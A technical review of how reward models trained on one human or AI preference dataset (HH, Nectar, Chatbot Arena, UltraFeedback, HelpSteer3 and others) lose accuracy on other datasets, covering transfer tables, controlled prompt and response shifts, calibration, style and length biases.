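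HH's strong average depends on safety, where the explicit HH model scores 74.05%, against 52.43% for UltraFeedback and 37.70% for Arena. Without the safety part, its average falls to 66.7% and UltraFeedback's rises to 75.1%. The Arena models' safety scores are too far below 50% to come from guessing, so these models must tend to give higher scores to the responses that the benchmark counts as worse. HH's high safety score is also hard to reconcile with the study using only the helpfulness half of HH, since crowdworkers choosing the more helpful answer tended to reject refusals. The pair counts, which indicate that it did use only that half, are still the better evidence, but they don't settle the question.

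All six models score below chance on the hard chat pairs, so these scores are little help in comparing training sets. The low scores reflect the limits of these models and datasets more than of reward models generally. An explicit reward model that Dong and colleagues built from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, using a mixture of ten preference datasets, scored 65.1% on those pairs and 87.8% on safety.

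The gap between the two kinds of model is widest on easy chat after training on HH, where the explicit model gets 89.33% and the implicit one 65.63%. This is the same pattern as on Nectar and Arena, but much larger. The implicit scores seem to be based on few examples. The three on easy chat exactly match 92, 63 and 90 correct answers out of 96 pairs, and the hard chat and safety scores likewise match whole numbers of correct answers out of 128 and 192 pairs. The explicit scores don't fit those totals. With 96 pairs, the standard error on 65.63% is nearly five points, which is too small to explain a gap of 24 points but large enough to put several of the smaller differences in doubt.

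## Cross-dataset tests with other datasets and newer models

Lin and colleagues' detailed results cover only Gemma-2B. In May 2026, Le and colleagues published a similar test using two newer and larger starting models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Their datasets included Anthropic's helpfulness data, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer3-Preference, but not Nectar or Arena. All their reward models are explicit.

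Their paper is mainly about weak-to-strong training, in which a small model labels the pairs that a larger model learns from. For comparison, they also trained the larger models on each dataset's original labels, which they call gold labels, although GPT-4 produced UltraFeedback's. These gold-label models are the ones to compare with Lin and colleagues' explicit models.

### Transfer that looks one-way

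The table gives the gold-label models' pairwise accuracy in percent, with italics for tests on the dataset the model was trained on.

| Starting model | Trained on | Anthropic Helpful | HelpSteer3 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Anthropic Helpful | *72.64* | 67.76 | 71.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HelpSteer3 | 60.98 | *79.34* | 73.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | UltraFeedback | 64.67 | 71.26 | *77.31* |
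| Qwen3-8B | Anthropic Helpful | *71.31* | 65.36 | 75.23 |
| Qwen3-8B | HelpSteer3 | 58.40 | *79.23* | 71.88 |
| Qwen3-8B | UltraFeedback | 62.99 | 69.73 | *77.43* |

The Llama model trained on HelpSteer3 falls from 79.34% on its own test set to 60.98% on Anthropic Helpful, a drop of 18.4 points. The model trained on Anthropic Helpful drops only 4.9 points when tested on HelpSteer3. Training on Anthropic's data seems to generalize better than training on HelpSteer3.

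But each model trails the other by almost the same amount on the other's dataset. The model trained on HelpSteer3 is 11.7 points behind the Anthropic-trained model on Anthropic Helpful, and the Anthropic-trained model is 11.6 points behind on HelpSteer3.

The two measures disagree because HelpSteer3 is the easier test for a model trained on it. From the definitions, for any datasets $S$ and $T$,

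$$\text{source drop}(S \to T) = \text{target shortfall}(S \to T) + A(S \to S) - A(T \to T).$$

Reversing the direction changes the sign of the last two terms, so the difference between the two source drops includes twice the gap between the models' accuracies on their own test sets. That gap is 6.70 points, so twice the gap accounts for 13.4 points of the 13.5-point difference.

Here are both measures for all six moves, in percentage points:

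| From → to | Source drop, Llama | Target shortfall, Llama | Source drop, Qwen | Target shortfall, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 → Anthropic Helpful | 18.36 | 11.66 | 20.83 | 12.91 |
| Anthropic Helpful → HelpSteer3 | 4.88 | 11.58 | 5.95 | 13.87 |
| UltraFeedback → Anthropic Helpful | 12.64 | 7.97 | 14.44 | 8.32 |
| Anthropic Helpful → UltraFeedback | 1.17 | 5.84 | −3.92 | 2.20 |
| UltraFeedback → HelpSteer3 | 6.05 | 8.08 | 7.70 | 9.50 |
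| HelpSteer3 → UltraFeedback | 5.84 | 3.81 | 7.35 | 5.55 |

Some asymmetry remains. On UltraFeedback, models trained on other datasets score 2 to 6 points below the local model, while UltraFeedback models score 8 to 9.5 points below the local models on the two human-labelled datasets. GPT-4's ratings may reflect a general idea of quality that most preference data teaches, and the human labels may reflect tastes more specific to each dataset, but the experiment doesn't test this. Gemma-2B's transfer between Arena and HH is also asymmetric when measured by target shortfall, so test difficulty can't explain every case.

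In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026), the worse direction of transfer depends on the measure. Nikulkov trained explicit reward models on HH, UltraFeedback and Skywork-80K, a curated mixture of about 80,000 pairs. The Skywork model falls from 92.6% on its own test set to 61.9% on HH, whereas the HH model rises from 72.2% to 74.0% on Skywork. Skywork to HH is therefore worse by source drop, with a loss of 30.7 points against a gain of 1.8. But HH to Skywork is worse by target shortfall, the gap to the model trained on the target dataset, at 18.6 points against 10.3.

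Nikulkov's results for HH and UltraFeedback also resemble Gemma-2B's. The UltraFeedback model gets 58.1% on HH, almost exactly the same as Gemma-2B, and has a target shortfall of 14.1 points. Le and colleagues' UltraFeedback models do better on Anthropic data, at 63% to 65%. However, their test set has 2,332 pairs, compared with 6,240 in HH's three helpfulness test files, and may contain an easier part of the data.

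Small differences in Le and colleagues' table need caution. Sampling error is about one point for an accuracy on Anthropic Helpful and 1.5 points on HelpSteer3, so the close match between 11.7 and 11.6 is partly luck. The paper describes its accuracies as means over three seeds, yet all 18 in the first table match a whole number of correct answers on a single pass through the test set. A mean of three runs would do that only about a third of the time. The reported standard deviations are also odd, since 14 of the 36 for gold-label models are either 0.72 or 0.77 and none is above 0.77. Treating the accuracies as single runs is safer, and the 8- and 12-point shortfalls are still much larger than the noise.

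The training sets also differ in size. Anthropic Helpful has 115,396 pairs, UltraFeedback has 53,748 and HelpSteer3 has 17,708. Training on HelpSteer3 gives the highest accuracy on the HelpSteer3 test set even though it is the smallest training set, so with a larger version, models trained on the other datasets would probably fall further behind on that test.

### When the local model is not the best

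For harmlessness, Le and colleagues used Anthropic's harmlessness data, PKU-SafeRLHF (pairs labelled for which response is safer) and RAIL (pairs labelled by several responsible-AI criteria). The Llama model trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data scored 72.54% on that dataset's test set, 92.64% on PKU-SafeRLHF and 90.24% on RAIL. Its accuracy was therefore 20.1 and 17.7 points higher on the other two datasets, mostly because Anthropic's pairs are harder to predict.

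On PKU-SafeRLHF, even the target shortfall is negative. The Llama model trained on that dataset scores 89.28%, which is 3.4 points below the Anthropic model and 7.2 points below the RAIL model (96.48%). The Qwen models show the same pattern. A shortage of data is unlikely to explain this, since PKU-SafeRLHF has nearly 27,000 training pairs and RAIL has fewer than 8,000.

The problem seems to be PKU-SafeRLHF's training pairs. The Llama model trained on them also falls 7.7 points short on Anthropic Harmless and 9.9 short on RAIL, and comes last on all three test sets. Perhaps the training labels are noisier than the test labels, or follow a slightly different standard. Measuring a target shortfall assumes that the local model shows what is achievable, which isn't the case here.

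### Weak labels and changed datasets

Weak-to-strong training adds a second possible cause of lost accuracy. The small model makes labelling mistakes, and the large model may copy them. Le and colleagues separate this from the effect of changing datasets by splitting the gap between the best locally trained model and a student trained on weak labels from another dataset:

$$A(m_T^{\text{gold}},T) - A(m_S^{\text{weak}},T) = \underbrace{A(m_T^{\text{gold}},T) - A(m_S^{\text{gold}},T)}_{\text{changing the dataset}} + \underbrace{A(m_S^{\text{gold}},T) - A(m_S^{\text{weak}},T)}_{\text{weakening the labels}}.$$

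The Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 with labels from a 1-billion-parameter teacher scores 54.42% on Anthropic Helpful. Its target shortfall, the gap between it and the local gold-label model, is 18.2 points. Changing the dataset accounts for 11.7 of those points and weak labels for 6.6.

That case is unusually bad for weak labels. Averaged over 24 moves between datasets, the dataset change causes a loss of 5.22 points, and weak labels add 1.15 points with the standard weak-to-strong method. About four fifths of the loss would therefore remain even with accurate labels on the source. The loss from weak labels ranges from 0.23 points with the paper's own method, ANCHOR, to 2.83 with the worst alternative. Weak labels can also help, as when the Llama student given weak labels on Anthropic Helpful beats its gold-label counterpart on HelpSteer3 by 1.1 points.

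The average shortfall of 5.22 points combines 8.4 points for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness. The harmlessness figure is low partly because it includes the four negative shortfalls on PKU-SafeRLHF. Without those four, the overall average would be 7.4 points.

### Earlier tests, and implicit models again

In an early comparison of this kind, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) tested reward models on preference data from Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Stanford in *Llama 2*. An explicit model from the OpenAssistant project got 67.7% on Anthropic's helpfulness pairs but 53.8% on Meta's. Meta's own explicit helpfulness model got only 63.2% on the same Meta pairs, so they were hard for both models. Meta's model got 71% to 80% on the Anthropic, OpenAI and Stanford data, but its training mixture had included such public data, so these scores don't show transfer to unfamiliar datasets.

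Liu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *HAF-RM*, compared explicit and implicit models within two groups of datasets. The chat group contains Anthropic Helpful, Chatbot Arena and Alpaca Human Pref, a small set of human choices between answers to instructions. The safety group contains Anthropic Harmless and Beaver Safe. They trained a model on each dataset and tested it on the rest of its group. These are the accuracies with Mistral-7B-Instruct, the strongest of their three starting models:

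| Trained on | Own test set, explicit | Own test set, implicit | Rest of group, explicit | Rest of group, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 76.20 | 74.29 | 67.60 | 53.15 |
| Chatbot Arena | 79.80 | 81.90 | 64.00 | 53.65 |
| Alpaca Human Pref | 56.30 | 60.30 | 63.80 | 59.45 |
| Anthropic Harmless | 72.70 | 70.30 | 74.30 | 71.00 |
| Beaver Safe | 80.80 | 92.70 | 70.50 | 68.90 |

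The explicit reward model trained on Anthropic Helpful averages 67.6% on Arena and Alpaca, about half a point below the 68.05% that models trained on those two datasets average on their own test sets. For implicit reward models, the same shortfall is 18 points. Lin and colleagues also found that implicit models do worse than explicit ones when the data shifts, but the difference here is much larger.

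The gap may be too wide to trust. On chat pairs from RewardBench, the implicit model trained on Anthropic Helpful scores only 18.9%, far below chance, so it ranked most pairs backwards. Lin and colleagues' equivalent, though smaller, scored 65.6% on RewardBench's easy chat pairs. Liu, Shen and colleagues attribute the low score to the DPO model's bias towards its own writing style, but a strong bias towards short answers or a flaw in the scoring could produce the same result. Liu, Shen and colleagues also describe nearly all of DPO's results on unfamiliar data as close to 50%, but within the safety group the implicit models score 66% to 71% for all three starting models.

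We also cannot tell from these groups whether similar datasets transfer better to each other, because every test on another training dataset stays within a group and there is no chat-to-safety result for comparison. Even within the chat group, the shortfall for explicit models ranges from half a point to 14 points, with the largest for Alpaca Human Pref.

Implicit and explicit reward models compare less consistently in Nikulkov's tests of newer models. On held-out Skywork-80K pairs, the implicit model is less accurate at every size, by 5.7 to 10.9 points. On RewardBench 2, a harder benchmark built from new human-written prompts, implicit rewards score 4 to 13 points higher than explicit ones with Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, but 15 to 21 points lower with Llama-3.1-8B and the two largest Qwen3 models. Explicit models therefore often do better under shift, but not always,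 and Nikulkov's implicit models are already less accurate on familiar data.

### Current reward models on Arena votes

Most strong public reward models now learn from broad mixtures of datasets. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark that can be used to compare these models on Arena votes. According to its announcement, *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, PPE has 16,038 human preference pairs from Chatbot Arena, with answers from 20 leading models and prompts in more than 121 languages. This is a different test from the 2023 Arena dataset, though both use visitors' votes.

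Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, ran many explicit reward models on PPE and trained eight of their own on 26 million curated pairs. A selection shows how little RewardBench scores used to say about Arena votes:

| Reward model | Main preference data | RewardBench | Arena votes in PPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starling-RM-34B | Nectar | 80.8 | 62.8 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | Mixture assembled by Dong and colleagues | 84.7 | 63.1 |
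| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | Built on an earlier Skywork model | 94.4 | 52.3 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | HelpSteer2, the predecessor of HelpSteer3 | 93.9 | 64.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3-0.6B | 26 million curated pairs | 85.2 | 65.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3-8B | The same | 93.7 | 70.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama-3.1-8B | The same | 96.4 | 77.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama-3.1-8B-40M | The same, plus discarded pairs with labels reversed | 97.8 | 79.8 |

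Starling's result is the closest here to a test of transfer from Nectar to Arena. Its 62.8% accuracy is only 1.4 points below the best of the earlier open models, which had up to twice as many parameters and much higher RewardBench scores. Before Skywork-Reward-V2, models with better general benchmark scores were almost no better at predicting Arena voters' preferences. GPT-4o, prompted to act as a judge, scored 67.7%.

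The best Skywork model scores 15.6 points above the older open models. Its accuracy of 79.8% also provides some evidence about noise in Arena votes. If label errors are random and no test data leaked into training, they affect at most about 20% of these pairs.

A smaller test in *DualEval* (June 2026) gives similar figures. It compared a proprietary reward model and a public one on 891 Arena pairs with a clear human winner. Pooled across four categories, accuracy is about 75% for the proprietary model and about 62% for the public one. Both do best on mathematics (87.5% and 70.8%). On generic prompts they get 74.2% and 59.6%, so a different mix of prompts could change the same model's Arena accuracy by several points.

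There is less recent evidence on HH, since none of the seven benchmarks used by Liu, Zeng and colleagues has a separate HH score. Nikulkov reports 61.9% accuracy on HH for a model trained on Skywork-80K, which suggests that a good curated mixture can still miss many of the HH crowdworkers' preferences. Training on HH itself helps less than might be expected. Gemma-2B reached 70.4% in 2024, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models reach 71% to 73%.

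*Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training a chat model, scores both Arena and HH pairs with the Qwen3-8B version of Skywork-Reward-V2. The average scores for the two responses in a pair are 17.06 and 12.08 on a large set of Arena votes, and −4.23 and −8.41 on HH. The gaps are similar, at 5.0 and 4.2 points, but a gap between averages does not give the share of pairs ranked correctly. The much lower scores on HH are not evidence about accuracy either, because a reward model's scores are comparable only within a prompt.

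### What a broad mixture can hide

Skywork-Reward-V2's improvement on Arena votes does not measure transfer. Its training pairs came from more than 40 public sources, including Dong and colleagues' collection, which contains a cleaned version of HH. They may also have included other Arena votes. Liu, Zeng and colleagues removed training examples that shared a run of 13 words or word fragments with a benchmark prompt, and later checked responses as well. This guards against memorised test pairs, but a model can still learn Arena voters' preferences from other conversations.

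The starting model also affects accuracy. Trained on the same 26 million pairs, Llama-3.1-8B scores 6.7 points higher on Arena votes than Qwen3-8B. If two papers used different starting models, a difference that large could easily be mistaken for an effect of the training data.

Curation seems to matter more than volume. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the first model, while about 290,000 curated pairs were enough to beat the previous best open model, which had 70 billion parameters. These results are averages over several benchmarks, so they don't show how much curation helped on Arena.

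A training mixture also has to cover the kind of data the model will be tested on. In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained generative reward models, which write a critique and then name the better answer instead of scoring each answer. Their 74,000 training pairs covered mathematics, code and safety. The model trained on all three together scored 58.1% on ordinary chat pairs from another benchmark, slightly below its 59.4% before training. The paper's improved method reached only 61.0%.

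Adding a subject to the mixture can also lower accuracy on the others. Training on mathematics alone lowered accuracy on RewardBench's safety pairs from 71.9% to 68.9%, and adding code lowered it to 68.0%. Adding safety data raised it to 82.2%, but accuracy on mathematics fell from 96.4% with mathematics data alone to 92.6% with all three subjects.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) trains a separate explicit reward model on 10,000 pairs from each of HH, PKU-SafeRLHF, UltraFeedback and SHP, a Stanford collection of Reddit preferences. Each model is a linear scoring layer trained on top of a frozen Llama-3.1-8B. All four are tested on the same UltraFeedback data, with labels from a Skywork-Reward-V2 model. Accuracy depends on the training set, partly according to how well its comparisons connect to those in the test. Training set size, starting model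 and test labels can't explain the differences, but the prompts, responses and training labels still change together.

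## Experiments that change only the prompts or only the responses

Cross-dataset tests can't show which change causes a loss, because the prompts, responses and judge usually all change together. The alternative is to take one test set, change one part of it and leave the rest alone. The changed test then has the same pairs and labels as the original, which avoids the main problem with the source drop, that the second test set may simply be harder or noisier than the first. An experimenter who can change prompts and responses independently can also run all four combinations and see whether the losses add up:

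$$\text{loss}_{\text{both}} = \text{loss}_{\text{prompts}} + \text{loss}_{\text{responses}} + \text{interaction}.$$

The weak point of these experiments is the labels, because people chose between the original responses and might choose differently between the changed ones. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) states formally that a rewrite preserves the label only if people prefer the same response before and after it. Few experiments check this with people on a large scale, so some of the accuracy losses they report may come from labels that no longer match people's preferences.

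### Translated summaries

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment of this kind in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They tested an explicit reward model from the OpenAssistant project, a version of DeBERTa, which is a small network that reads text but does not write it. The test data were human choices between two summaries of a text, a kind of data the model had trained on. The text is the prompt, and the summaries are the responses. They machine-translated the prompts, the summaries or both from English into French, German and Spanish, and kept the original labels. The table gives percentages averaged over the three languages.

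| Translated | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.3 | 14.5 |
| Prompts | 70.3 | 10.8 |
| Responses | 65.7 | 20.0 |
| Both | 64.4 | 19.8 |

Translating the responses lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, compared with 2.0 points for translating the prompts. In each language, the loss was 5.9 to 7.1 points for responses and about 2 for prompts. The two average losses sum to 8.6 points, close to the 7.9 points lost when both were translated, so there was little interaction.

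The mismatch between an English post and a French summary probably doesn't explain the drop in accuracy, because translating the post as well lowered accuracy by another 1.25 points. Translation errors are a more serious concern. Machine translation can blur a small difference that decided the human choice, and the original label may then be wrong for the translated pair. This could account for some of the 6.6-point drop.

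LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted and replaced words at random, at increasing rates. At a rate of 25%, this added the words "juryman", "vasty" and "trombidiid" to a sentence about a troubled relationship. Accuracy again fell further when the noise was in the responses than when it was in the prompts. Even with completely random prompts, accuracy fell less than the researchers expected, which suggests that the model made little use of the prompt. A clumsy summary looks bad whatever the post was about, so experiments on summaries may understate how much prompts matter in chat.

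### Confidence that does not fall with accuracy

Calibration error measures whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The confidence of a reward model in a pair is the Bradley–Terry probability it gives to the response it ranks higher, which is always at least 50%. LeVine and colleagues sorted the pairs into ten bins of equal width by confidence and computed

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\,\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\,\big|,$$

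where $|B_m|$ is the number of pairs in bin $m$, $N$ is the total number of pairs, and $\text{conf}$ and $\text{acc}$ are the average confidence and the accuracy within the bin. If a model is right on 80% of the pairs where it is 80% confident, that bin adds nothing to the error.

Calibration error rose from 14.5% to 20.0% with translated responses but fell to 10.8% with translated prompts. If the model was overconfident in every bin, calibration error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. Its average confidence would then have been about 87% on the original pairs, 81% with translated prompts and 86% with translated responses. Accuracy fell 6.6 points with translated responses, but confidence would have fallen only about one point, so a developer monitoring confidence would have had almost no warning of the drop in accuracy.

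With a little word noise in the responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence. With a lot, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on clean text. This improvement is less impressive than it sounds, because a model can be well calibrated on gibberish by being right about half the time and about 50% confident. LeVine and colleagues say that word noise does not represent any real-world shift, and that the labels may no longer be correct under heavy noise. Results on translated text were much like those with about 15% word noise, a level at which the model is overconfident.

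### News articles and newer responses

The two controlled tests by Lin and colleagues are closer to ordinary use, and they include implicit models. Both tests used Gemma-2B.

The prompt-shift experiment used summaries of Reddit posts for training and summaries of news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail* for testing. The same group of people had labelled all the summaries. The responses had to change along with the prompts, because a summary of a Reddit post cannot serve as a summary of a news article. A real change of topic always changes the responses too, and only artificial changes such as translation avoid this.

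To test response shift, they trained on UltraFeedback and kept its validation prompts, but generated new responses with Meta's instruction-following release of Llama-3-8B and a version that had gone through further rounds of DPO. GPT-4 then labelled the new pairs by UltraFeedback's original procedure, which avoids the problem of outdated labels.

Lin and colleagues give no exact figures for these tests but report that the implicit model consistently did worse than the explicit one under both shifts. Razin and colleagues later found a similar pattern with paraphrased and translated responses. The comparison is fair because both models were tested on the same pairs.

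Each model's own drop in accuracy is harder to interpret. UltraFeedback compares responses from models as different as GPT-4 and Falcon, whereas each new test set apparently compares responses from a single model. Those responses should be closer in quality and so harder to rank, even for a reward model that transfers perfectly. Lin and colleagues did not train a reward model on the new responses, so there is no baseline for telling how much of the drop comes from poor transfer and how much from a harder test.

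### Paraphrases and other rewrites

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 transformations to the pairs in RewardBench and kept the labels. They tested seven explicit reward models and three generative ones, but no implicit ones. The table shows how many points of accuracy six of the explicit models lost. "Back-translation" means translating the English into Spanish and back five times. The first three transformations in the table changed both prompts and responses. The last changed only the prompt, by replacing each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet.

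| Explicit model | Paraphrase | Back-translation | One word deleted | Prompt in cipher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 14 | 15 | 3 | 26 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 16 | 15 | 2 | 25 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 11 | 12 | 0 | 22 |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B | 10 | 5 | −1 | 5 |
| InternLM2-20B | 8 | 14 | 3 | 25 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 15 | 13 | 4 | 19 |

These transformations should not matter, but they caused large losses in accuracy and changed the order of the models. After 18 of the 28 transformations, the explicit model that was most accurate beforehand lost its lead.

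Some of the accuracy loss probably comes from paraphrases that changed the meaning. Wu and colleagues checked their paraphrases by hand only on a small scale, and RewardBench has many pairs in which a single detail decides the label. The loss also depends on the subject. Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of an explicit model they trained on HelpSteer2 by 5.0 points on ordinary chat and 11.8 on safety.

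Wu and colleagues' clearest result from changing only the responses comes from the mathematics problems in RewardBench, where every correct solution has its final answer in a LaTeX box and every wrong one has it under the heading "Answer". When they swapped the two formats, the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model fell from 95% to 73%, while that of InternLM2-20B stayed at about 95%. The mathematics had not changed, so the Skywork model must have relied partly on the format.

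*Preference Instability in Reward Models* searches for paraphrases that cause errors in a particular reward model. GPT-4o repeatedly rewrites the words that most influence the score until the reward model's preference flips. This method can show that such paraphrases exist, but not how often ordinary rewording causes errors.

### New prompts for the same responses

The cipher results suggest that responses don't always matter more than prompts. With the prompt in cipher, accuracy fell by about 20 points or more for five of the six models in the table. The seventh explicit model, GRM-Llama3-8B, fell from 92% to 28%, so it preferred the worse response in most pairs. On RewardBench, a model often needs to know what the user asked for, such as when judging whether a refusal is appropriate. Still, the six models in the table scored 60% to 68% with the prompt in cipher, so they could rank many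 pairs correctly with little information from the prompt.

*RMGAP* (2026) tests more directly whether reward models use the prompt. Each item has four responses in different styles. For each response, there is a prompt written to suit it, in three different wordings. The responses stay the same, but the best one changes with the prompt. The Qwen3-8B version of Skywork-Reward-V2, an explicit reward model, scores 93.7% on RewardBench but 70.0% on this test.

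Smaller changes to the prompt seem to do little. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) gave the same Skywork model identical responses under prompts that differed only in the race or gender mentioned. Scores were systematically higher under the white and male versions, but a change that raises both scores in a pair equally would not reverse their ranking. Each response also scored slightly higher under the prompt it was written for, by about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender. *Rufus-Air* found that this model's scores for the two responses in Arena and HH pairs differed by 4 to 5 points on average, so shifts of 0.09 or 0.15 points would reverse few rankings.

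### Short answers and long ones

The most relevant test for HH, Nectar and Arena varies the style of the responses. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) starts with a correct answer by GPT-4o and a version with a factual error, then presents each in three styles: short (about 40 tokens, or word fragments), long plain text (350 to 410 tokens) and long text with Markdown formatting (420 to 490 tokens). The label depends on the facts, so changing the style should not affect it.

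The models they tested included 13-billion-parameter models that Ivison and colleagues had trained on each of the three datasets, both as explicit reward models and with DPO. The HH and Nectar training sets had 60,000 pairs each. Liu, Yao and colleagues give the same size for Arena, but that dataset has only about 20,000 usable pairs. The table gives accuracy on the chat questions, in percent.

| Trained on | Kind | Correct answer more elaborate | Same style | Wrong answer more elaborate |
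|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | explicit | 61.2 | 59.7 | 52.8 |
| HH | implicit | 60.3 | 71.0 | 73.8 |
| Nectar | explicit | 74.5 | 48.1 | 15.9 |
| Nectar | implicit | 90.2 | 63.6 | 15.1 |
| Arena | explicit | 87.6 | 54.3 | 12.6 |
| Arena | implicit | 96.5 | 76.1 | 22.0 |

A model that always chose the longer or more heavily formatted answer would score 100% in the first column of accuracies and 0% in the last. The explicit Arena model comes close, at 87.6% and 12.6%. Both Nectar models also strongly prefer elaborate answers. The explicit HH model prefers them only slightly, and the implicit HH model leans towards the plainer answer.

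This difference could explain some of the results for Gemma-2B. Suppose that the judges of Nectar and Arena tend to favour longer, better formatted answers, as the models trained on their choices do. An implicit HH model that favours plainer answers would then lose accuracy on both datasets, while an explicit one that slightly favours elaborate answers would lose less. An implicit Arena model would already favour the kind of answer that Nectar's judges tend to choose, which fits the Gemma-2B results, where the implicit Arena model did slightly better on Nectar than the explicit one. A preference for plain answers would also help explain why Liu, Shen and colleagues' implicit HH model scored only 18.9% on RewardBench's chat pairs. However, this account combines results from different starting models, and nobody has tested it directly.

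In the same-style column, however, implicit models are 11 to 22 points more accurate than explicit models trained on the same data. Over all four subjects in RM-Bench (chat, mathematics, code and safety, with all styles included), they lead by 2.0 points after training on HH, 4.7 after Nectar and 5.3 after Arena. Lin and colleagues found the opposite on average. One difference is that the two answers in an RM-Bench pair can differ by a single wrong word, whereas preference datasets usually compare answers that differ throughout. Liu, Yao and colleagues suspect that the reference model helps, because scores computed without it were 6 to 14 points less accurate.

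Style also affects implicit models. When the wrong answer is more elaborate than the right one, the implicit Nectar model loses 48 points compared with pairs of equal style, and the explicit one loses 32. For Arena, the implicit model loses 54 points and the explicit one loses 42.

The paper gives the size of the chat part as both 129 and 183 questions. The accuracies fit 183, so each has a standard error of up to about four points. That error is too small to explain the contrast between HH and the other two datasets, but it makes the explicit HH model's 8-point preference for elaborate answers less certain. The strongest explicit models of 2024 had the same problem as the Nectar and Arena models. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, for example, scored 94.7% when style favoured the correct answer and 33.9% when it favoured the wrong one.

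### How well these changes stand in for HH and Nectar

HH's replies are mostly short conversational turns, while Nectar's answers are mostly long. Translation changes nearly every word of a response but keeps its approximate length, its layout and, if done well, its quality relative to the other response. The paraphrases in *reWordBench* are no closer to the shift from HH to Nectar, because Wu and colleagues told the paraphrasing model to keep the style. Word noise produces text that no chatbot would write. These experiments show that unfamiliar wording can make reward models less accurate, but they provide little evidence about the effects of length and format.

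RM-Bench changes the length and format of answers by roughly the right amount to imitate the shift away from HH. But its published same-style averages combine pairs of short answers with pairs of long ones, so they leave out the most useful comparison, whether a reward model trained on HH's short replies is worse at judging two long answers. GPT-4o also wrote nearly all the chat answers, so RM-Bench barely tests the effect of changing which models write them. Those models differ between HH and Nectar, which changes the kinds of mistakes a reward model has to notice.

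The rewrites suggest that the explicit model's loss from HH to Nectar may be larger than it looks. Paraphrasing alone lowered the accuracy of Wu and colleagues' HelpSteer2 model on chat by 5.0 points, while explicit Gemma-2B lost only 1.49 points from HH to Nectar, a shift that changes far more than wording. The models differ, but the comparison fits the earlier evidence that HH is a hard test, which makes the loss look smaller.

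No published study appears to vary the prompts, responses and judges separately between HH, Nectar and Arena. Some of Nectar's prompts come from HH, so testing an HH-trained model on only those prompts would keep the prompts nearly fixed while changing the responses and the judge. Having GPT-4 relabel HH's original pairs would change only the judge.

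## What each dataset's labels reward

The labels contain some evidence about why a reward model's accuracy falls when it is trained on one dataset and tested on another. For any feature of a response, such as its length or a refusal, researchers can check how often responses with that feature win. The model should do well if the labels in both datasets favour the same features, but what it learned in training will lower its accuracy if they favour opposite ones. A feature may also be common in one dataset and nearly absent from the other, so that the model either can't learn it from the training data or can't use it on the test data.

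The evidence comes from four studies. All the reward models they trained are explicit, and none of the studies analysed Nectar.

### Length

Le and colleagues give average lengths, in tokens, for the six datasets in their transfer tests:

| Dataset | Pairs where the preferred response is longer | Length of preferred response | Length of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 59% | 56 | 162 |
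| UltraFeedback | 56% | 275 | 182 |
| HelpSteer3 | 56% | 389 | 565 |
| Anthropic Harmless | 43% | 38 | 149 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 38% | 82 | 61 |
| RAIL | 34% | 47 | 137 |

Preferred responses in UltraFeedback are about five times as long as those in Anthropic Helpful, and those in HelpSteer3 are seven times as long. HH therefore gives a reward model little training on responses as long as those in the other two datasets. But the longer response is preferred more often in all three helpfulness datasets, so a preference for length learned from HH still helps on the others. The benefit is small, since always picking the longer response would be right in 56% to 59% of pairs, only 6 to 9 percentage points better than guessing.

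On Anthropic Helpful, some trained models are only slightly more accurate than the rule of picking the longer reply. The models that Le and colleagues trained on HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback score 58% to 65% there. Lin and colleagues' explicit Gemma-2B models do worse on HH, scoring 54% after training on Arena and 58% after training on UltraFeedback. If their test pairs resemble the ones in the table, picking the longer reply would have been more accurate than either model.

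In the harmlessness half of HH, the preference for length reverses and the longer response wins only 43% of the time, presumably because a short refusal often beats a long harmful answer. A model that had learned only to favour longer responses would therefore score a little below chance on harmlessness. This effect is too small to explain why Bai and colleagues' models did so much worse than chance on the half of HH they weren't trained on.

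Datasets with similar lengths don't reliably transfer better to each other. For the Llama models, the target shortfall averaged over both directions grows with the difference in length, from 5.9 points between UltraFeedback and HelpSteer3 to 6.9 between Anthropic Helpful and UltraFeedback and 11.6 between Anthropic Helpful and HelpSteer3. But for the Qwen models, the shortfall is larger for the first pair (7.5 points) than for the second (5.3). Three pairs of datasets are also too few to separate the effect of length from other differences between the datasets.

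Le and colleagues give no response lengths for Arena or Nectar. The closest evidence comes from RM-Bench, where models trained on either dataset usually chose the longer, more formatted answer even when it contained the error. This is direct evidence of what the models learned, but only indirect evidence of what Arena's voters and GPT-4 preferred.

### How to find preferences nobody has named

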